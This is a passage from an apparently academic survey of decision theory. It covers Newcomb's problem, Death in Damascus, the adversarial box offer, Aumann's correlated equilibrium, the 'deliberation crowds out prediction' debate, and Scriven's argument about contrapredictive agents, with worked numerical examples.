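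*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) drops the restriction for a small Newcomb problem with prizes of $10 and $1. The predictor reads the agent's policy, her probability p of taking one box, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is its accuracy. The agent compares whole policies instead of single acts. Her expected payoff in dollars is ten times the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing, plus (1 − p), and this rises with p when α is above 0.55. In simulations she took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. The predictor's rule is continuous, but it rewards a high probability of one-boxing, which Hoang's predictor would punish, so she has no need to mix.

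### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a problem in which the predictor works against the agent without reading her credences. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city using a highly reliable prediction, and she dies only if he has chosen the city she is in tomorrow. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) assigns a value of 10 to survival and subtracts 1 for fleeing.

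| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| She flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death predicts the agent's location correctly 99% of the time, whether she stays or flees. Staying has an evidential value of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and fleeing has a value of 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. Evidential reasoning favors staying, since she will almost certainly die either way and staying saves the cost of the journey. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent who sees that Death will be wherever she goes and so has no reason to pay for the trip. It criticizes the causal reasoner for treating Death as able to predict everything he does except his final decision.

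The causal values depend on q, her credence that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so they are equal when q is 0.45. If she is sure she will stay, q is 0.01 and fleeing looks better by 8.8. If she is sure she will flee, q is 0.99 and staying looks better by 10.8. Philosophers call this decision instability, because whichever city she settles on, she would rather go to the other.

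Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent's act credence moves towards whichever act currently looks better, also works with causal values. If her credence in fleeing is 0.2, then q is about 0.21, fleeing is worth 6.94 and staying 2.06, so she becomes more inclined to flee. If her credence in fleeing is 0.8, the values are 1.06 and 7.94, and she moves back. She comes to rest at a credence of about 0.449, where q is 0.45 and both acts are worth 4.5. (Khan gives 0.474. That is 9/19, which would be the balance point for q if dying in Aleppo were worth 0, but the table has it at −1.)

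Unlike the threshold version of Hoang's problem, Death in Damascus has a fixed point. Causal theorists disagree about what an agent should do when she reaches it. In Skyrms's model she can only stay or flee, so she ends up undecided. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce treat the mixture as something she can choose. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. An agent who settles firmly on either city can foresee this.

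Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, makes a similar recommendation but doesn't think that foreseen regret is always irrational. In his view, the mistake is to act too soon. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes his principle that an agent should act on her expected values only if they reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Her own inclination to flee is evidence about where Death is, so she has to keep recalculating until this evidence stops changing her mind. Plommer (2015) objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that, in many of these cases, Arntzenius's mixed decisions depend on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's version.

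An agent who is indifferent between staying in Damascus and leaving still has to do one or the other. As the blog post *Dicing with death* observes, if deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. If Death can predict the tie-breaker, the agent still dies 99% of the time, although she calculated that each act was worth 4.5. If he can't, she survives about half the time.

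Arif Ahmed strengthened this point by offering the agent, for a small fee, a coin that Death cannot predict. Suppose fleeing is free, so the two cities are otherwise alike, and the coin costs 1. Tossing the coin gives her an even chance of survival, for an expected value of 4, while choosing a city predictably is worth 0.1. But an agent who reasons causally will never pay for the coin, because she values staying at 10q and fleeing at 10(1 − q), and at least one of these is always 5 or more.

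Deliberation does not always lead an evidential reasoner to the same mixture. Khan applies Huttegger's model, in which deliberation gradually removes the correlation between act and prediction, to Death in Damascus, and finds that the outcome depends on how the correlation disappears. The agent ends up with the same credence that Death is in Aleppo whether she stays or flees. If that credence is above 0.45, she stays, and if it is below, she flees. In many cases she therefore becomes certain of one city, which is not what Joyce recommends.

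The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a version with no fixed point. Death predicts the agent's choice of city correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill the agent at once if the agent ends up undecided. Going firmly to either city gives the agent a 40% chance of survival, yet once she has settled on one she would prefer the other. The only state in which she wouldn't want to switch is indecision, which gets her killed. Death's sister is a predictor that reads credences, and Schwarz thinks decision theory needs to cover such cases.

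Death becomes a predictor of this kind if he goes to whichever city the agent thinks she is more likely to visit. She could then work out where he will be, as Hoang's agent can work out where the prize is, but she would have to give herself at least an even chance of going there.

### The adversarial offer

In Death in Damascus, the agent cannot avoid playing. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a problem in which she can decline at no cost, but still plays if she follows causal reasoning.

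A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomise in a way that she is unable to predict.

If the buyer purchases a box, it contains $3 with a probability of only 0.25. The seller therefore expects to gain $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. The purchase has an evidential value of −$0.25 for the buyer, so by evidential reasoning he should buy nothing.

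To find the causal values, let p₁ be his credence that she predicted he would buy box 1, p₂ that she predicted box 2, and p₀ that she predicted neither. These add up to 1.

1. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁.
2. The two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.
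3. At least one of them is therefore one half or more.
4. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

A buyer who follows causal reasoning always buys a box. As soon as he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth less than he paid.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit himself to refusing the boxes, and he knows that he will reason causally on Tuesday and buy one. On Monday he views that purchase as an outside observer would, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

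None of the three options on Tuesday is ratifiable, meaning that none would still look best to a buyer who knew he was going to choose it. Whichever box he knew he would buy, he would prefer the other. If he knew he would buy nothing, he would expect both boxes to be full and want one. Tossing a coin that the seller could not predict would be a stable choice. She would be right about his box only half the time, and he would expect to gain $0.50.

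Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal decision theory never requires the buyer to use the coin, because he is at best indifferent between using it and picking a box himself. They also describe a seller who can see whether the buyer randomises and takes the money out of the boxes if he does. Randomising then causes him to lose $1, so he goes back to picking a box himself and losing $0.25 on average.

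The seller relies on predicting what the buyer will do. She would do worse if she could only read his credences and had no data beyond his. Suppose he is sure to buy one of the boxes, and she puts $3 only in the box he thinks he is less likely to buy. If his credence that he will buy that box is c, he expects to gain $3 × c − $1. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1 he expects to lose $0.70, but with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 he expects to gain $0.20. He expects her to profit only when c is below one third.

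One possible repair is to let the buyer consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the distribution that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Another repair is to have him follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This saves him the $0.20, but he still buys a box when the seller offers him only the Tuesday choice.

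### Are these tests fair?

A causal theorist may object that any way of deciding will do badly if somebody sets the rewards against it. Somebody could pay people for following a particular theory, for example, and every other theory would then do worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that we can't expect a theory to earn the maximum in every problem. But they think it is more serious to lose money voluntarily when one could have declined and lost nothing. People also have an incentive to seek out anyone who loses money this way, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gives money away.

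The objection seems stronger against Hoang's problem, where two agents can take the same box and get different rewards because they had different credences about what they would do. An agent with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 wins by taking box 2, but an agent with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 loses by taking it, because her prize is in box 1. If Hoang had used this to rank decision theories, the losers could fairly complain. But the theorem applies to every agent who is unsure what she will do, whatever theory she follows, so it gives none of them an advantage. It refutes only the claim that some way of deciding always lets an agent expect to choose well. Anyone who wants to keep that claim has to exclude rewards that depend on credences, as Hutter did in AIXI's framework.

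Whether it is reasonable to exclude such predictors depends partly on whether they are possible. The adversarial offer works even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the seller is right 55% of the time about which box a causal buyer will take, she can put $2.10 in the other box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, while the seller expects to gain $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.055. Most people are predictable enough for this, even when they are trying not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

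Some unstable problems are harder to set up. Neal argues that a two-stage variant called Newcomb insurance can't be set up with ordinary statistical prediction, and that it would require simulating the participant's thoughts. He accepts that causal reasoning may be unstable in this variant, but thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible choice.

Reading a person's credences is harder than beating them at rock-paper-scissors, because Hoang's predictor needs the agent's whole prior and everything she has learned, which nobody could collect about a person. It is much more feasible if the agent is a computer program whose code and inputs the predictor has. Oesterheld and Conitzer also use such a program as an example of a buyer who can't make himself unpredictable. For people, the main reason to take Hoang's problem seriously is that his proof depends on what the agent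 believes about the predictor, and she could have good evidence for that belief even if it were false. The theorem would still not apply to her if, as some philosophers hold, a deliberating agent should have no credences about her own choice, because the predictor would then have no such credences to read.

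## Can a shared prior cover the agent's own choice?

Hoang's impossibility theorem requires an agent to have credences about her own choice, as does any argument in which she and the predictor share a prior over what she will do. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used such priors to model rational play, but some philosophers deny that an agent can have credences about a choice while she is making it.

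### Rational players with a common prior

In the model, a state of the world specifies everything any player might be unsure of, including what each player does. The players share a prior over the states, and each has an information partition. Each player knows his own act, so he does the same thing in every state within a cell of his partition. He is rational at a state if, given what he knows there, no other act would have a higher expected payoff.

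Aumann argues that players can still choose whatever they like even though the state includes their acts. He says the states describe the game from the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose.

According to his theorem, if every player is rational at every state, the distribution of the players' acts is a correlated equilibrium. Whatever holds at every state is common knowledge, so he also states the condition as common knowledge of rationality. Suppose chance draws a combination of acts from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player learns only his own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by departing from his part while the others keep to theirs.

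One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

| | The second gives way | The second drives on |
|---|---|---|
| The first gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| The first drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose chance picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with a probability of one third. A driver whose part is to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or drive on, so he expects 4 from giving way and 3.5 from driving on. A driver whose part is to drive on knows that the other will give way, so he expects 7 from driving on and 6 from giving way. Neither can expect to gain by departing from his part, and each gets 5 on average. If the drivers randomised independently, they would each get 4⅔ on average in equilibrium.

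In the theorem, nobody hands out parts. Each player's own information leads him to his act, and the proof runs as follows.

1. A player does the same thing throughout each of his cells. He is rational, so no other act would have a higher expected payoff in that cell.
2. Take all the cells in which he does act j, weight each by its prior probability, and add up. No alternative to j does better over these cells as a whole.
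3. A player who knew only that his part was j would therefore have no reason to do anything else. This holds for every act and every player, and the common prior supplies a single distribution for all of them, which is a correlated equilibrium.

Aumann also argues that the priors themselves must be common knowledge, because a state that did not specify everyone's prior would be incompletely described. This establishes that everyone knows which prior goes with each state, but the priors could still change from one state to another, as they do in Lederman's counterexamples to the 1976 agreement theorem.

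### A predictor that knows everything the agent knows

Suppose one player is a predictor whose partition is finer than the agent's. The agent knows her own act, so the predictor knows it too and is never wrong. It doesn't need to simulate her or have any record of her past choices.

In the earlier four-state example, the agent's evidence left all four states open, although she took one box in states 1 and 3 and both in states 2 and 4. Aumann's requirement splits her cell into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The better-informed forecaster could tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, but it now lacks some of her data. To have all her data as well as its own, it must identify every state, and then its forecast is always 0 or 1.

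Her credence about her own act is now also always 0 or 1. The ratio in Hoang's threshold theorem, σ²/(p(1 − p)), becomes 0/0 and can't be used to recommend an act. His theorem applies to an agent who is still unsure what she will do, but the players in Aumann's model have already decided.

### Newcomb's problem as a game

We can turn Newcomb's problem into a two-player game by giving the predictor a payoff of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

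| | The predictor expects one box | The predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000; 1 | $0; 0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000; 0 | $1,000; 1 |

Let x be the probability that she takes one box and the predictor expected her to, and let y be the probability that she takes one box and the predictor expected her to take both.

1. Whenever she takes one box, taking both would have earned her $1,000 more. A correlated equilibrium therefore requires that −1,000 × x − 1,000 × y be at least 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so x and y are both 0.
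2. She takes both boxes with probability 1.
3. The predictor gains by being right, so it expects both boxes with probability 1 and leaves the opaque box empty.

She gets $1,000, and the predictor makes no mistakes. The common prior doesn't affect her choice, since step 1 works for any prior she might have.

To compare the two acts evidentially, we need the probability that she finds the million given that she takes one box. By the usual definition, this is the probability that she takes one box and finds the million, divided by the probability that she takes one box. Both probabilities are 0, so the evidential value of one-boxing is undefined.

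This doesn't refute one-boxers, because Aumann's definition of rationality evaluates the alternatives causally. Suppose an agent knows she is taking one box and gives a probability of 0.9 to the million being there. To evaluate taking both, Aumann keeps the 0.9 and changes only her act, so he counts one-boxing as irrational. An evidential theorist would replace the 0.9 with the probability that the million is there given that she takes both. Both calculations use the same prior and the same information.

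Aumann explains that a player who seems to condition on his own choice is really conditioning on the information that led him to it. He would still have that information if he chose differently, so his beliefs about the other players shouldn't change. This argument is close to the tickle defence and open to the same doubt, because an agent's choice may also reveal which decision rule she follows.

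Neal remarks that Newcomb's problem would be trivial if all the participants were perfectly rational. If rationality requires one particular choice, they would all make it, and the predictor would need no skill to foresee it. Nobody would make the other choice, so the predictor's past successes would not show how reliably it could predict someone who did. The problem is therefore only a puzzle if participants might choose either way.

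### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a deliberating agent has no credences about which option she will choose. Levi, who coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for this view, defends it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the thesis in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that the agent does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all.

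Levi prefers to state the weak thesis in terms of what the agent has ruled out. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it is possible that it won't. Similarly, as far as the weak thesis goes, he would allow an option to have probability 0 as long as the agent hasn't ruled out choosing it.

Levi applies the thesis only to the choice at hand, so the buyer in the adversarial offer may predict on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, as long as he isn't yet deliberating about that purchase.

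### The betting arguments

Spohn's argument starts from the idea that people's betting behavior reveals their credences. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $45, a bet that pays $100 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.45, and many Bayesians would say that this is her credence. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument in steps, which we can illustrate with the prizes in Newcomb's problem.

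1. The agent reasons causally, so she thinks that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.
2. Someone offers her a bet that costs $2,000 and pays $3,500 if she takes one box. If she buys it and takes one box, she gains $1,500 on the bet and gives up $1,000, so she should accept.
3. Another bet costs $1,000 and pays $1,750. It would gain her only $750, which is less than the $1,000 she would give up, so she should refuse.
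4. The price is four sevenths of the stake in both bets. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the net gain and not on the ratio of price to stake.
5. She has no betting rate for taking one box. If credences are betting rates, she has no credence in it either.

Step 2 assumes that she is sure to take one box once she has bet on it. Rabinowicz objects that she could be sure of this only if she were certain of her own rationality. She could then work out which options she was certain not to choose, and the weak thesis rules out such certainty.

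A revised argument requires only that she would probably take one box if she bought the bet. Offering her the bet then makes one-boxing more likely, so her response cannot measure the credence she had before the offer. But the same is true of choices she will face next week, because a large enough bet would give her a reason to change those too. If the argument worked, it would rule out many credences that Levi accepts.

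Rabinowicz concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek gives an everyday example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because the bet would keep him awake. It would be odd to infer from this that he has no credence about falling asleep when there is no bet.

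Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't influence the choice. The agent agrees to a price before she has any idea whether she will have to buy or sell the bet. Suppose her credence that she will take both boxes is 0.7, and the bet pays $100 if she does. At $60 she would expect to lose $10 if she had to sell, and at $80 she would expect to lose $10 if she had to buy. If she judges each agreement by its worst case, she accepts only a price of $70. He admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, so this is a poor way to find out credences.

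Levi's own argument also uses a bet, but it turns on what counts as an option.

1. The agent can take one box or both, and she prefers to take both. She can also buy a bet that pays $100 if she takes both.
2. She now has four options, because she can combine either choice with buying or refusing the bet.
3. At any price below $100, the best option is to buy the bet and take both boxes. At exactly $100, this is still as good as any other option. Her betting rate for taking both is therefore 1.
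4. If her credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will take both.
5. By the weak thesis, an option that she has ruled out is not open to her. Taking one box is therefore not an option.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best options would ever be open to anyone. Principles of rational choice would have nothing to exclude.

Levi avoids this result by denying that she has credences about her options.

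Rabinowicz objects to step 3. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to combine the bet with taking both boxes but refuse to pay $100 for the bet alone, because she might take one box and lose her money. Levi replies that this doubt does not arise in his example, because the combination is one of the agent's options and she therefore controls whether she carries it out. He agrees that an agent who must judge the bet without controlling the choice may have credences about what she will do, but he says she is no longer deliberating.

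This reply makes it hard to see the betting rate of 1 as a credence. She can make sure of winning, so she would pay up to $100 whatever her credence was before the offer. Levi himself says that a betting rate in these circumstances does not reveal a degree of belief. He also accepts that an agent can have coherent credences about her options. He objects that she cannot use them to calculate the expected value of the options she is deciding between, so they are useless to her.

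Hájek finds other gaps in the argument. A rational person needn't be certain she is rational. Even if she is certain she will choose rationally, she may have to deliberate to find out which choice is rational, and she hasn't ruled anything out until she finishes. She also remains able to do things she is certain she won't do. For example, someone who has firmly decided on red wine could still order white.

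### What an agent can do with credences about her own choice

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. An agent chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so its probability doesn't affect her decision. Rabinowicz answers that credences about her options would do no harm, and could help her decide which options are worth considering. Such credences also explain why an agent facing Death in Damascus keeps changing her mind.

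In Aumann's model, a player needs probabilities for his own acts mainly to work out what the other players expect him to do. An agent facing a predictor likewise wants to know what it expects her to do. If the predictor is a better-informed forecaster, its forecast of an act must on average equal her own credence that she will perform it, so without that credence she could not have an expected value for the forecast.

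Under the strong thesis, she also couldn't have a credence about the contents of the opaque box. Suppose she thinks that the million is there with probability 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. If her overall credence that it is there is 0.6, her credence that she will take one box must be (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.625. Her credence about the box therefore implies a credence about her own choice, which the thesis forbids. A causal theorist can recommend taking both boxes without either credence. In Death in Damascus, however, causal reasoning requires a credence that the thesis would forbid.

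Levi accepts consequences of this kind and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that people usually do what it has predicted, and points out that this doesn't tell the agent how likely each prediction is given what she does. Suppose 90% of predictions of each kind come true. If she thinks the two predictions were equally likely, one-boxing has an evidential value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If she thinks the chance of a one-box prediction was one in 10,000, the values are about $899 and $1,011. To calculate these values, she must assign unconditional probabilities to the predictions, and these determine her act credence.

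The difficulty disappears if the problem specifies the predictor's reliability separately for people who take one box and people who take both, as Neal's conditions do, because the agent then has the conditional probabilities she needs. Rabinowicz suggests that evidential decision theory could still work under the strong thesis by using probabilities conditional on acts without assigning probabilities to the acts themselves.

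But if she learns too much about the predictor, she will have an act credence whether she wants one or not. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and she also learns that each kind of prediction comes true 90% of the time. Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions give two equations in two unknowns. If a is the probability that she takes one box and b is the probability that the predictor expected it, then a = 0.1 + 0.8b and b = 0.1 + 0.8a. The only solution is a = b = 0.5.

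### The clash with a common prior

A shared prior over combinations of acts creates the same problem. The probability that the agent takes one box is the sum of the probabilities of the two combinations in which she does, one for each prediction. Rabinowicz points out that a common prior over joint actions therefore gives every player a probability for her own act, which the strong thesis rules out. He doesn't know whether Aumann's assumption could be weakened to avoid this conflict. Levi questions correlated equilibrium because of the conflict. Hájek instead counts correlated equilibrium among the useful ideas that need credences about one's own acts.

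A weaker assumption would give each player only the probabilities of the others' acts conditional on his own. The test for a correlated equilibrium needs only these probabilities. In chicken, each driver would think that the other gives way with probability one half if he gives way himself, and with probability 1 if he drives on. But if each driver knows the other's conditional probabilities, and knows that both sets come from one joint distribution, he can solve Rabinowicz's equations and find that he gives way with probability two thirds. The drivers could avoid this only if they didn't know each other's probabilities, and then it would be hard to say that they had a common prior.

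Two-boxing in the game version of Newcomb's problem is compatible with the strong thesis. Following the philosopher Frederic Schick, Rabinowicz replaces common belief in rationality with mutual belief, in which each player believes that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on, but needn't believe that she is rational herself. The predictor believes that the agent is rational in Aumann's sense, so it expects her to take both boxes. She believes that the predictor believes this, so she expects the opaque box to be empty. She can reach this conclusion and take both boxes without having a credence about her own choice.

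### Deciding as a way of knowing

Hájek objects that, on the strong thesis, credences would vanish when someone starts to deliberate and return when she finishes. Bayesians hold that only new evidence should change a credence, and starting to deliberate provides none. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that real people's credences always have gaps of this sort, because updating takes time. (DARC stands for "deliberation annihilates reflexive credences", Hájek's name for the thesis.) In their example, Miss Marple is 75% sure that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking about it. During that time, her old credence is out of date and she doesn't yet have a new one.

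Faster thinking would shorten such a gap, but Liu and Price also give a reason that doesn't depend on speed, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. He argues that people normally answer questions about their own minds by looking at the world. Someone who wonders whether she believes it is raining considers whether it is raining. Similarly, someone who wonders what she is about to do normally answers by deciding what to do. The owner of a bed and breakfast, for example, might ask a guest whether she will have toast and also whether she expects to order it. While the guest is making up her mind, the second question only repeats the first. She could answer it as the owner would, from her record at earlier breakfasts, but she would then be predicting herself the way she would predict somebody else.

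Liu and Price therefore defend a narrower claim than the strong thesis. They argue that while an agent is deciding, and takes responsibility for the decision, she can't also treat her choice as something to predict from evidence. She may still have a record of her earlier credence, a credence based on a tentative decision, or a phone that predicts her choice. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about whether to call such things the agent's credences. They note that Joyce, who thinks deliberating agents can have beliefs about their own acts, agrees with Levi that nobody should reason "I will probably do this, so I should do it".

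Hájek thinks an agent is better placed than onlookers to predict her own choice, since she alone can feel which way she is leaning. Liu and Price agree that she has special knowledge, but think she gets it by deciding. On either view, the predictor can have a credence about what she will do. Liu and Price's argument doesn't rule this out, because the predictor isn't making the choice for her.

The core matters more when the predictor reads credences. In Hoang's impossibility theorem, the agent finds the prize by consulting her credences about which box she will take. If she can consult only a record from before she began to deliberate, and the predictor used the same record, she can still find the prize. The proof then shows only that, by her earlier credences, she would probably choose badly, not that she must still think so while deciding.

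### Can the agent divide the work?

Hoang divides the agent into an epistemic system and a decision system, which is one way to let her keep credences about her own choice. The epistemic system never deliberates, so it can predict the decision system as it would predict another person. Rabinowicz considers a similar view, in which one module has credences about the agent's options and another makes the choice without access to those credences. He doesn't see why the second module would need to be shielded from the credences if they do no harm.

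Conditional probabilities can still be undefined after the agent is divided into an epistemic system and a decision system. Suppose the epistemic system calculates the evidential value of each act and knows that the decision system always picks the act with the higher value. It can then predict the choice with certainty, so the other act has probability 0 and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Hoang avoids this by assuming that the epistemic system gives every act a positive probability because it can't be sure what the decision system will do.

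This makes the value of an unlikely act depend on what the agent believes about her own lapses. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes, and thinks she would take one only by a lapse. If she thinks lapses come from random events after the predictor has examined her, taking one box is no evidence that the million is there, and taking both has the higher evidential value. But suppose she thinks the predictor foresees some lapses with certainty and has no information about the rest. Under Hoang's coin rule, evidential reasoning then favors taking one box if the predictor foresees more than about one lapse in a thousand. In that case, if her decision system followed evidential reasoning, she would be wrong to think that only a lapse could make her take one box.

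Hoang's division therefore answers the worry that nobody can deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time. It also lets an agent and a predictor share a prior over the agent's acts, as long as she is unsure how her decision system works. An agent who is certain that she will choose rationally, and knows which choice is rational, needs a different solution.

### Conditioning on an act of probability zero

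Another repair, which Hájek prefers, is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. They can then exist even when the condition has a probability of 0 or no probability at all. For example, the probability that the agent takes one box, given that she takes one box, should be 1 even if she is certain that she won't.

Aumann's model assumes that the agent is rational at every state. In the Newcomb game, this means that she one-boxes at no state, so we can't condition on her one-boxing. To do so, we have to loosen the assumption by adding a state in which she irrationally takes one box, and give that state a prior probability of 0. Her rationality is then no longer common knowledge, although everyone can still be certain of it.

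The probability of a million given that she takes one box is now defined, but it could be anything, even though the million is in the box with probability 0 in the equilibrium. If the conditional probability is 1, the predictor would have foreseen even this choice, and the evidential value of one-boxing is $1,000,000. If it is 0, her choice would have surprised the predictor, and the evidential value is $0. The evidential value of two-boxing is $1,000 in both cases.

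An evidential reasoner could therefore be certain of taking both boxes only if she thought the predictor would have failed to foresee her taking one. If she thinks it would have foreseen either choice, she takes one box, and everyone can be certain that she will. The predictor then fills the box, and she gets $1,000,000. The predictor is always right in both cases. But in each case she is certain not to make one of the choices, and she must have a view about what the predictor would have expected if she had made it.

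Conditioning a common prior on evidence cannot supply that view, because nobody expects any evidence about a choice that has a probability of 0. We can supply it instead by stipulating that the predictor is equally reliable about both choices. But then the agent and the predictor can have the same unconditional probability for every state and still disagree about what her taking one box would show. To rule this out, they would also have to share the probabilities conditional on choices that both are certain she won't make.

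## Can a prediction be perfect when the agent has the same information?

An agent who has the predictor's prior and all its data can work out its forecast herself. If she dislikes being predicted, she can then do something other than what was forecast. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over whether anyone could predict such a person, even in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later.

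### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person "contrapredictive" if she cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option she gets. Suppose a diner values fish at 5 and soup at 3, and gains another 3 if the waiter has failed to predict her order. If he predicts fish, she orders soup, because soup is then worth 6 to her and fish is worth 5. If he predicts soup, she orders fish, because fish is then worth 8 and soup is worth 3.

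Scriven's proof assumes that the agent is contrapredictive and rational, that she knows what information the predictor has, and that she has time to work out everything it implies about her choice.

1. Suppose the information implies that she will take a certain option, and that she will in fact take it.
2. The predictor is rational, so it predicts that option.
3. She can draw the same conclusion from the same information, so she knows what the predictor expects.
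4. She therefore takes a different option, which contradicts step 1.

The predictor's information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. If the information is all true, it implies none. Scriven thinks this is worse for the predictor than having to keep a prediction secret, because in this case it has no correct prediction.

The argument rules out certainty but not every forecast. If a predictor has only true data and is certain that an agent will one-box, she will. But a contrary agent who knew that the predictor was certain would take both boxes. So if she and the predictor share a prior and all their data, the forecast probability of one-boxing cannot be 1, and for the same reason it cannot be 0. It could be 0.5, for instance if she tosses a coin whenever the data imply nothing definite about her choice.

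Scriven thinks the agent could defeat statistical forecasts too. If the predictor concludes that she takes one box r% of the time, she can take one box (100 − r)% of the time instead. When r is 50, these two rates are the same, so she would have to pick a different one.

Elections raise the same difficulty. Herbert Simon had shown that a published forecast of a vote can come true even though voters react to it. Scriven replies that there may be no such forecast if their reaction jumps at 50%. Suppose 52% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, but 4% of voters would desert her if she were forecast to win. She would then get 48% if forecast to win and 52% if forecast to lose, so either forecast would be wrong. A similar jump left the agent in Hoang's box problem without a consistent credence.

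An onlooker might still foresee what the agent will do by predicting that she will defy the predictor. She can defy the onlooker too only if she has a third option, because with n options she can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. If she must take either one box or both, and two observers make different predictions, one of them will be right.

Scriven also considers the objection that if we knew everything about a person, he would have to do what we predicted. He proposes a test in which somebody guesses aloud whether the person will turn his head left or right, and the person turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the one an omniscient predictor would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is below one in a thousand, so the person has almost certainly defied an omniscient predictor's answer at least once. But the test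 assumes that such a predictor would have had an answer to announce. Scriven admits that passing requires only the ability to hear a prediction and do the opposite.

### Who finishes calculating?

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the two parties, whom they call the predictor and the avoider, can both finish their calculations when they face each other. They agree that it doesn't help the predictor to expect defiance and reverse its answer, because the avoider will defy whatever answer it finally reaches. But the predictor's failure matters only if it had enough computing power to finish its calculation, and the avoider can defy the result only if she has enough to finish hers.

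We can test this by counting steps for two machines that simulate each other. Suppose simulating one step of the other machine takes one step, and answering afterwards takes one more. The predictor has P steps and the avoider has A. If either runs out of steps before answering, its answer defaults to "one box".

1. To follow the avoider through all A of her steps and then answer, the predictor needs at least A + 1 steps.
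2. To follow the predictor through all P of its steps and then do the opposite, the avoider needs at least P + 1.
3. P would have to be larger than A, and A larger than P, so they cannot both finish.

| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Prediction | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1,000 | one box, by calculation | one box, by default | Correct |
| 1,001 | 1,002 | one box, by default | both, by calculation | Wrong |
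| 1,000 | 1,000 | one box, by default | one box, by default | Correct by luck |

Either machine can win if it has a few more steps than the other. (The predictor must also take its steps before the avoider chooses, so it needs faster hardware and not just more patience.)

The count assumes that neither machine has a quicker method than simulating every step, but Scriven's premise would fail even with shortcuts. If the predictor announces only conclusions it has correctly derived, and it derives that the avoider will take one box, then she will take one box. She therefore cannot both work out the prediction and defy it.

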